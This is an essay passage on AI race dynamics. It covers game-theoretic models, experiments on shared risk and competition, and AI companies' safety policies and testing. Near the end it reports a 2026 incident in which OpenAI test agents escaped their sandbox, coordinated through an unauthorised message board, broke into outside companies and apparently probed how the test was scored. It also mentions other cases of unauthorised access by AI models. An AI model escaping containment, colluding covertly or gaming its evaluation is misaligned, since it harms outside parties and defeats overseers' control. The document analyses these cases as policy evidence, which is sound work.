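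Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that shared ruin does not restrain a race at all, however terrible it is. Two players compete to deploy AGI worth V. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π, and if it goes wrong each player loses D, whoever was responsible. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

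follower: −(1 − π)D

Leading is better than following whenever πV is greater than I. The term for ruin is the same in both lines, so it cancels.

Suppose I = 1, π = 0.85 and D = 100. Leading is better than following once V exceeds about 1.2, but the leader expects to gain from deployment, after counting the danger to itself, only once V exceeds about 18.8. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because rational players would deploy there even though they expect to end up worse off. If D doubles to 200, the upper limit rises to about 36.5 but the lower one does not move, so a worse disaster widens the region without deterring anyone from deploying.

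Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the devastation of a nuclear war is a reason to wait rather than strike. A government that expects its rival to build a dangerous AI regardless would gain no such protection by holding back. This seriously weakens any hope that rivals will treat AI as the nuclear powers treated the bomb.

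The problem gets worse if players trust their own precautions more than their rival's. Suppose a player thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 0.9 and its rival's with probability 0.8. If D, the loss from an unsafe AI, is 100, then building AI first is worth an extra 10 to that player. This extra value grows with D, so the players who fear AI most may race hardest.

Tan's remedies work by giving the leader and the follower different payoffs. One is a penalty that only the deployer pays, but it would have to be 2D to reflect the harm to both players, and Tan concedes that nobody could put up that much. Another is to share the prize. In the example above, the leader would wait as long as is best for both only if the follower were guaranteed about 48% of the prize.

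### The assumption that divides them

Tan and Roussel et al. differ mainly on whether one side's choice changes the chance of ruin. Suppose a rival is already racing, which creates a 15% chance of ruin. A second country can stay out and get nothing, or join and have a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 1 if there is no ruin.

Joining the race might add no risk, for instance because only the first AI matters and both countries are equally careless. The risk of ruin is then 15% either way, and the country that joins gains an expected 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 of the prize, so joining is better than staying out however bad ruin would be.

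But each country's AI might be separately dangerous, in which case joining the race raises the risk of ruin by 12.75 percentage points, from 15% to about 28% (1 − 0.85²). The expected prize is 0.7225 × 0.5, or about 0.36 of the full prize. Racing is therefore worthwhile only if the loss from ruin is less than about 2.8 times the value of the prize (0.36 ÷ 0.1275).

In general, a state does better by racing until the loss from ruin exceeds the increase in its expected prize divided by the increase in the risk of ruin. In Roussel and colleagues' model, joining an equal rival in the race raises that risk by less than 3 percentage points, so a state will not pause alone until the loss from ruin is almost nine times the value of the prize.

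Whether joining a race adds risk depends on technology and behaviour, which game theory cannot determine. Joining adds risk if a second dangerous system can still do harm after the first exists, or if the newcomer makes the rival hurry. It adds little if the rival was about to deploy anyway. Tan's result relies on this last case, because it compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now. Tan also assumes that AI becomes safer with more research time, so if the rival would have waited, deploying now increases the danger, and the risk of ruin no longer cancels out of the comparison. The suicide region seems a plausible description of the last weeks of a close race, but a much less convincing one of the years before.

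*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, takes a position between these two. In its model, two countries each develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the second receives B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. Countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to finish first, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates finishes first with probability x, which is less than one half.

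A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and bears c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the gain is 2.4, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is 2 and a stag hunt if c is 3. A greater danger can therefore prevent a race, as Roussel and colleagues found. If the rival has already accelerated, however, both countries bear c whatever the second one does, so the danger no longer affects the second country's decision, as in Tan's model. Once the race has started, neither country will slow down unless it expects the other to do the same.

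Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Until then, they earn returns from ordinary AI, and each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. The threat works if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and steady development yields more than a mutual race. If AGI seems imminent, the countries have little future income to lose, so the threat is weak. A belief that AGI is near can therefore undermine restraint even if it is wrong. A later RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), added risks that build up over time and found that they could create conditions for cooperation.

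### Competing companies

No higher authority can impose a pause on states, but a government can impose one on the companies in its country. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculated how much difference a binding rule would make to three competing AI labs. The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A faster lab is more likely to win a commercial prize, but speed leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the prospects of all three. The binding rule sets the same share for every lab, at the level that maximises their joint profit.

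| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the critical period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, common rule without a limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

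The figures for three racing labs are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research. Gan then adjusted the strength of the commercial contest until the labs in the model chose that share. The 69 months is calculated from these assumptions. The model therefore shows how much a common rule would slow labs racing at this speed, but it is no evidence that real labs are moving that fast.

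The difference comes from what a lab demands before it will accept a month's delay. Under the common rule, a month is worth waiting if it cuts the accumulated danger by at least r, the monthly rate at which labs discount future profits, which Gan sets at 0.25%. A racing lab demands

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term is larger than r because each lab counts only its own loss from a catastrophe and ignores the losses of the others. The second is the benefit of taking the prize from a rival, which is worth nothing to the industry as a whole because some lab will win it anyway. With three labs, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the total is about 8.3%, or 33 times what the common rule requires.

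The result is less dramatic when the starting risk is lower. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule reduces it to about 4%, and a racing lab demands about 7 times as much as the rule does. The commercial contest also accounts for less of the gap between racing and the rule, an average of 44% instead of 65%. A research share of 0.06% is close to a halt. Gan's measure of joint profit also leaves out the benefits customers would lose by waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. The version that limits the delay to a year is probably a better guide to what a government might try, but it leaves a much larger risk.

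Gan uses the model to assess safety audits like those in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs would raise the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, but it would be about 4% if labs used the same share for safety under a common rule. In this model, audits reduce the danger but leave each lab with as much to gain from speed. Gan does not model how well auditors do their work.

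One lab's restraint also has a limited effect. If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls by 18 percentage points to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. In this model, a lab that slows alone does therefore lower the risk, contrary to the popular claim that it achieves nothing.

Openness has a much larger effect. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them. Gan presents this as an ideal case. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and their publications also help foreign competitors, which the model omits. This omission matters for Harari's argument because a government that could impose the common rule at home might refuse to for fear of a competitor abroad.

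### More competitors and hidden capabilities

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed and the danger rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect to be worse off if they achieve AGI, much as in Tan's suicide region. Mergers can therefore benefit society in some circumstances, and so can a cautious public competitor.

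Armstrong and colleagues found that more competitors usually mean more danger, but that additional teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more for winning than neglecting safety does. Only weak teams neglect safety in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

In most of these models the players choose once, but in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances steadily but more slowly than AI can at full speed, and a disaster is possible only while the most capable AI is ahead of safety knowledge. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves, which means keeping their AI level with safety knowledge.

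Suppose that a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's profits by 20%, that equal progress by its rival lowers them by 10%, and that safety advances half as fast as AI can. If both firms race, the profits of each grow about 5 percentage points a year faster than if both pace themselves. Assume also that being ahead of safety carries a constant risk of disaster. Their conditions then give three outcomes:

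- If the risk is below 5% a year, the firms race, and lasting restraint is impossible.
- If it is between 5% and 10%, either racing or pacing can sustain itself, as in a stag hunt.
- If it is above 10%, pacing can sustain itself and permanent racing cannot.

The upper limit is 10% because a firm gains that much from its own additional progress. Above 10%, a leader does better by slowing for a while, even against a rival that never slows.

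In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger promotes restraint because the leading firm controls the danger. If it slows down, the most capable AI stays within safe limits until the follower catches up, and the follower then has the same reason to slow down. In Tan's model, the leader lacks this control because its rival is ready to deploy at once. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

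Restraint is harder if firms can hide what they have built. A firm that secretly breaks the pace can build a lead before its rival notices and responds, so a longer delay makes cheating more attractive. If the risk of disaster is high enough, pacing can survive any delay. In the example above, if firms discount future profits at 15% a year and the risk of disaster is 7.5% a year, pacing can survive even if cheating takes about six years to discover. At a risk of 5.5%, it survives only if discovery takes about one year or less.

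Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour openness about internal capabilities, although Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge can increase the danger. The two results are compatible because teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so they can learn only how close the race is. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other, so they also learn whether a rival is keeping to a pause, which gives both a reason to keep to it. Inspections should help most when there is already an agreement to check, and could do harm without one.

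### What the models take for granted

Nobody has measured the chance that a race to superintelligence would end in ruin, or how much worse than defeat decision-makers would consider ruin, so models have to assume these values. Small differences in them can change which game a government faces. If ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, a government that puts the risk at 8% faces a prisoner's dilemma, and one that puts it at 12% faces a stag hunt. No available evidence can distinguish 8% from 12%, and the estimates that Gan cites range from 5% to 75%.

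The models also assume much of what Harari needs to prove. In them, rivals want to be first, the winner gets most of the prize, and precautions take time. If safer AI also sold better, or if the second country to build superintelligence gained nearly as much as the first, rivals would have much less reason to race. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that a state is not a single calculating player. A president who faces an election within four years may make a choice that is bad for the country over twenty years.

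Equations also cannot show that real people respond to these incentives. Experiments can test this on a small scale. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more readily when they were behind.

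## Experiments with people on racing and shared danger

To see how people behave under these incentives, researchers have paid volunteers to play simplified versions of races and disasters. Others have measured how competition affects working scientists, or watched officials and students act out an AI crisis.

### The AI race experiment

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired volunteers online and told each to act as a company in a technological race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose whether to develop safely or unsafely. A safe choice moved a company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half and paid slightly more that round. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that had gone furthest by the end won 100 points,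 worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only a player who won or tied risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair. In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who are always safe end with 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk is 10%, 27 if it is 60%, and 7 if it is 90%. Even at 90%, players still had an incentive to be unsafe, because a single unsafe round against a rival who is always safe wins the whole prize at a risk of only 10%.

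Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose safely more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to help predict unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. Players made the unsafe choice about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and 64% of the time in a 10% version that the researchers added later.

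The researchers then did an exploratory search for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that 338 participants made after the first round. A search like this can turn up patterns by chance, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the results. The clearest pattern was imitation. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. In a model that allowed each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the effect was less than half as large as in the main analysis and just missed statistical significance.

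The evidence for the finding in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker still. In the simple analysis, players who were behind were no more likely to make unsafe choices, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Falling behind predicted unsafe choices only in a more elaborate analysis, and only when both players had just been safe. Even that result was barely significant (p = 0.048, where the usual limit is 0.05). When a player had just been unsafe and their rival had been safe, the estimates suggest that being ahead made another unsafe choice more likely.

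Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play came from competition. An unsafe winner also risked only their own earnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm the loser too. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the risk of shared ruin would make people more careful or, as in Tan's model, make no difference.

### When everyone shares the danger

In 2008 the evolutionary biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues tested a game in which players share the danger and nobody gains by beating anyone else. Six people start with €40 each, and in each of ten rounds they each put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps whatever they have not paid in. If it falls short, they lose that too with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution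 in climate change mitigation* (2018) describes these rules and reports a later experiment that repeated the 90% version.

A player who pays the fair share of €20 has €20 left. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50%, and €36 when it is 10%, so paying clearly makes sense only at 90%. Even at that risk, only five of ten groups reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50% and none at 10%.

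Groups do far better if they can talk first and know exactly what they have to achieve. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 German students into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged contributions, but neither was binding.

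In some groups, the students knew the threshold was 150 chips. In others, they knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. A computerised wheel picked it afterwards. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether the loss was exactly €15 or between €10 and €20.

| What the students knew | Average total pledge | Average total contribution | Groups that avoided disaster |
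|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not significantly affect cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold made it collapse. Sixteen of the 20 groups with an unknown threshold bought so few chips that disaster was certain. The other four bought enough to have a 7% to 20% chance of avoiding disaster, but none of them avoided it.

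The incentives explain most of this, because not knowing the threshold turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine students each buy 15 chips, the tenth student's last five chips cost €5 and save that student €15, so they are worth buying. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also receives the €0.05 that every chip pays. A €1 chip therefore returns only €0.20 to the buyer, although it is worth €2 to the group.

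In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed when uncertainty about the threshold was below a certain level and fail when it was above it, and their new experiment strongly supported this. With the payoffs of the 2012 game, an expensive chip becomes worth its price to the buyer when the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 50 would teach scientists a great deal but would not change anyone's incentives.

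These games count against the simplest version of Harari's argument. The students had no authority above them and could break their promises freely, yet 18 of the 20 groups that knew the threshold avoided disaster. Rivalry did not cause the failures, since no player could gain from another's loss.

AI seems closer to the game with an unknown threshold. Nobody knows how capable an AI system must become before people could lose control of it, so each developer can hope that one more step is safe. Governments also disagree about whether a threshold exists, whereas every student knew that falling short would cost at least €10.

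### Scientists racing to publish

Scientists who race to publish first have more at stake than volunteers in a game, because the race affects their careers. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, an objective measure of quality. Hill and Stein predicted how important each structure would be from facts scientists knew beforehand, such as how many papers already dealt with the protein.

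Important structures, at the 90th percentile of this scale, were 4 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th percentile, an increase of 60%. Scientists completed them more than two months sooner, but the finished structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, roughly the distance from the middle of the field to the bottom quarter.

The link between a protein's importance and the poor quality of its structure barely changed when Hill and Stein controlled for complexity, which suggests that the cause isn't simply that important proteins are harder to work on. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose mission is to deposit a wide variety of structures. These groups care less about publishing first, and only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. If difficulty were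 the cause, the link should have been just as strong among these groups, but it was weaker. In a survey experiment across several sciences, researchers reported working faster and making fewer quality checks when Hill and Stein described a project as highly competitive.

In a companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that teams beaten to a structure received 21% fewer citations than the winners. These scientists rushed for a much smaller prize than in many models of an AI race, which assume that the winner takes nearly everything.

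Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, usually by running a new experiment at a typical cost of $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. These findings are strong evidence that competition makes skilled professionals cut corners when somebody can repair the damage later, but much weaker evidence about work in which a mistake could kill the people who make it.

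### Role-played AI crises

Role-play exercises get closer to the decisions governments would face, but they are much less controlled. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge developed Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play the governments of the United States and China and technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort, and can keep some decisions secret. A facilitator decides the outcomes, often by rolling dice.

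*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, though games at conferences had up to 60. The players included university students and staff from AI companies, insurers and think tanks. At least 39 games included people working in or training for AI development or governance.

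The same events recurred in many games:

- When research was public, the companies almost always raced one another.
- In most games, governments raced through their companies, for example by funding them.
- In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing.
- In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or to build the most advanced AI together, usually at least one of them secretly broke the agreement.

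In almost every game, facilitators explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait until it was safer. No team delayed for that reason, even though many players already knew about the risks and had argued for safety earlier in the game.

The designers built some of this outcome into the rules, so it is weaker evidence for Harari's view than it looks. They arranged for companies to race ahead unless governments acted early, and gave each team conditions for victory. The three facilitators had helped to design the game and are among the paper's four authors. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they pushed the stories in particular directions. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied on memory and some reports to clients. The players freely chose not to wait, but they had little reason to postpone the climax of a game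 they had an afternoon to win. Most of them came from Europe and the United States, so the games show how Westerners imagine a Chinese government would act. They generally portrayed that government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one.

RAND has run similar exercises with more senior players. Each simulates a two-hour meeting of a committee of the National Security Council, which advises the US president. Rich Girven, one of the organisers, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on ten of these exercises, which were about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. The 119 participants included senior government officials.

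*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario closest to an arms race. In six runs, participants learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company believed it had already reached AGI and wanted the government's support.

Participants were divided over whether to race. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or obstructing China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage also favoured a more aggressive response. Roussel and colleagues' model predicts a similar split. But because the Chinese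 programme was scripted, the exercise shows how Americans might respond to a rival's move, not whether two governments would provoke each other into racing.

### From volunteers to governments

The people in the AI race experiment had an average age of 28, and 44% lived in or came from South Africa. They received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more. The share of their choices that were unsafe, 56% or 64%, cannot be used to predict how often an AI company will skip a test. Comparisons between versions of a game are more informative. Barrett and Dannenberg drew all their groups from the same student population, so differences between the students are unlikely to explain why groups succeeded when they knew the threshold and failed when they did not.

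Cooperation could be harder in real negotiations than in these games. Players learn the result and collect their money within an hour or two, whereas governments would pay now to protect people decades later. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes an experiment, also led by Milinski, in which players cooperated less when the reward was some weeks away, and less still when it went to future generations. Poorer players also paid a disproportionate share of the cost of avoiding disaster in both *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023) and the 2018 experiment, and governments of poor countries might well refuse to do the same.

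Other differences could make cooperation easier. Governments can talk for years, inspect one another's facilities and punish cheating, while players in most of these games could do little more than announce their intentions. Even limited communication helps. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), groups, including groups of people from different cultures, did better against a shared danger when members could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. Communication had no effect on committed free riders, however, and an agreement on AI might fail because of a single one. Only two of Barrett and Dannenberg's 20 groups with a known threshold suffered the disaster, each because one student contributed far less than promised.

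## What competition has done to safety at AI companies

The volunteers in these experiments played for a few pounds, while the companies building the most advanced AI have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. We can look for the four signs of a runaway race in these companies' real decisions by examining their spending, written policies and internal memos.

The companies respond to one another. In December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's management declared a "code red", as Grant and Metz (2022) reported in *A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business*. Three years later, when Google's Gemini 3 model was winning users, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also declared a code red. He postponed work on advertising so that staff could improve ChatGPT, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Declares 'Code Red' as Google Threatens AI Lead*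 (2025). But supermarkets also respond to each other's price cuts, so the first sign alone is weak evidence of danger.

### Spending and the pace of releases

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta pay for much of the computing that advanced AI runs on. In the table, the figures for the first two years come from a February 2025 count by the Financial Times, those for 2025 from a later count by Tom's Hardware, and those for 2026 from the companies' plans, which Fortune reported in October.

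| Year | Capital spending by the four companies | Rise on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $151 billion | |
| 2024 | $246 billion | 63% |
| 2025 | about $410 billion | 67% |
| 2026 (planned) | up to about $740 billion | 80% |

The counts may treat leases slightly differently, and some of the money goes to warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. Even so, the yearly increase has grown from $95 billion to $164 billion to about $330 billion. But as with the military spending of 1908 to 1914, this acceleration does not show that the companies are reacting to one another.

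A company with no rivals would still have built many of these data centres, because customers are paying for AI. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic had two profitable quarters in a row in 2026 and that the company puts its potential market at $30 trillion. Demand is a less convincing explanation for the haste. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their businesses brought in. A monopolist could wait to see whether customers turned up, but a company with rivals might lose them for good by waiting. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". No public figures separate the spending that demand would have justified from the spending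 that fear of rivals added.

Gaps between releases have shortened too. Anthropic took more than 14 months to replace its largest model, Claude 3 Opus, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and then released three successors in under nine months. The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted four new models from Google in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026. Many of these releases are modest updates, so counting them exaggerates the speed of progress.

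Some of the acceleration has technical causes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. In June, Anthropic disclosed that its model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This feedback would speed up even a company with no rivals, though competition gives companies less reason to slow down.

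### What the companies promised

At first, competition helped spread safety promises. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to stop training more powerful models if it lacked safeguards to match their dangers. OpenAI published a similar Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes one way it works. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is also "very real". He also admits that his strategy works best for a leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the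 Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into both races at once, and that this is a bad bargain if the "top" is still far from safe.

The companies later allowed themselves to loosen their safety requirements if a rival did. In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote to its policy saying it might lower its own requirements if another developer were about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protections, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Tan's bleak result depends on the same assumption.

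OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause does not itself lower OpenAI's safety requirements, but it makes them depend partly on its least careful competitor.

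Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped the promise to stop. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy separates the measures it will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry, and the strictest are now among the recommendations. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

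This is the clearest case of the third sign, because a company weakened a promise and gave its rivals' progress as a reason. Anthropic said it also weakened the promise because tests for dangerous capabilities were harder to interpret than it had expected and governments had not passed the rules it had hoped for. A company can behave better or worse than its policy requires. For example, nine months after removing its promise to stop, Anthropic delayed a model on safety grounds.

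### Less time for tests

Reports of shortened testing go back to the start of the chatbot competition. In January 2023, Grant's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight* described an internal Google presentation that proposed to "recalibrate" the level of risk the company would accept when releasing AI and to create a faster route through its fairness and ethics reviews.

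The best-documented case involving a named rival is OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Executives wanted to present the model before Google's annual developer conference, which began the day after the release. Seetharaman (2024) reported in *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* that safety staff had little more than a week, worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. People familiar with the project said a later analysis found that the model was more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed. OpenAI's own assessment, published that August, put the model within the limits for release.

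*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, April 2025) draws on accounts from eight people familiar with OpenAI's tests. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some of those who examined a new model, o3, had less than a week. Criddle's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

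Automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, so a shorter test is not necessarily worse. But one person who tested GPT-4 told Criddle that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. In Hill and Stein's study, later teams could repair most of the hurried work, but a company cannot easily withdraw a capability that people have already misused.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

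In July 2026, weak safeguards at OpenAI affected other companies. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents when they escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies, according to Axios. One was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

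The agents disregarded their instructions, but nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei still considers the incident a warning, because more capable agents with the same disregard could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over much of the internet's computing, though this is a forecast by someone arguing for a slowdown.

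Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), reports that two employees had told executives months earlier that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces this exchange and concludes that a greedy company made a bad choice.

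It is harder to say whether competition caused the break-in. For that to be true, competition must have set the release date, the date must have been the reason for the thin monitoring, and better monitoring must have been able to stop the agents. The exchange is good evidence for the second condition but is not evidence for the other two. A company with no competitor can also have deadlines, because customers and investors are waiting. Joshua Saxe, of the security firm Abundant Security, said OpenAI's weaknesses were what one would expect of a company more focused on beating competitors than on protecting its own systems. He was giving an outsider's opinion, and nobody has published a document in which an OpenAI executive refuses a safeguard because of a rival.

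Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, instead blames poor security combined with careless training that inclined the models to behave this way, and adds that other AI companies are not much better (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has also disclosed an incident. These companies may all have been hurrying, or perhaps nobody yet knows how to contain such agents reliably. If nobody knows how, a slower company would have had the same accident a little later, unless it had used the time to learn.

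### Calls to slow down

The companies' conduct in 2026 fits a runaway race least well on the fourth sign, the failure of restraint. In June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for an internationally coordinated way to pause. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter had more than 1,200 signatures on its second day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and nearly 1,400 by mid-September.

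The letter was more modest than its reception suggested. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Its signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, according to SmarterX. OpenAI backed the letter in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, saying that AI might one day speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it.

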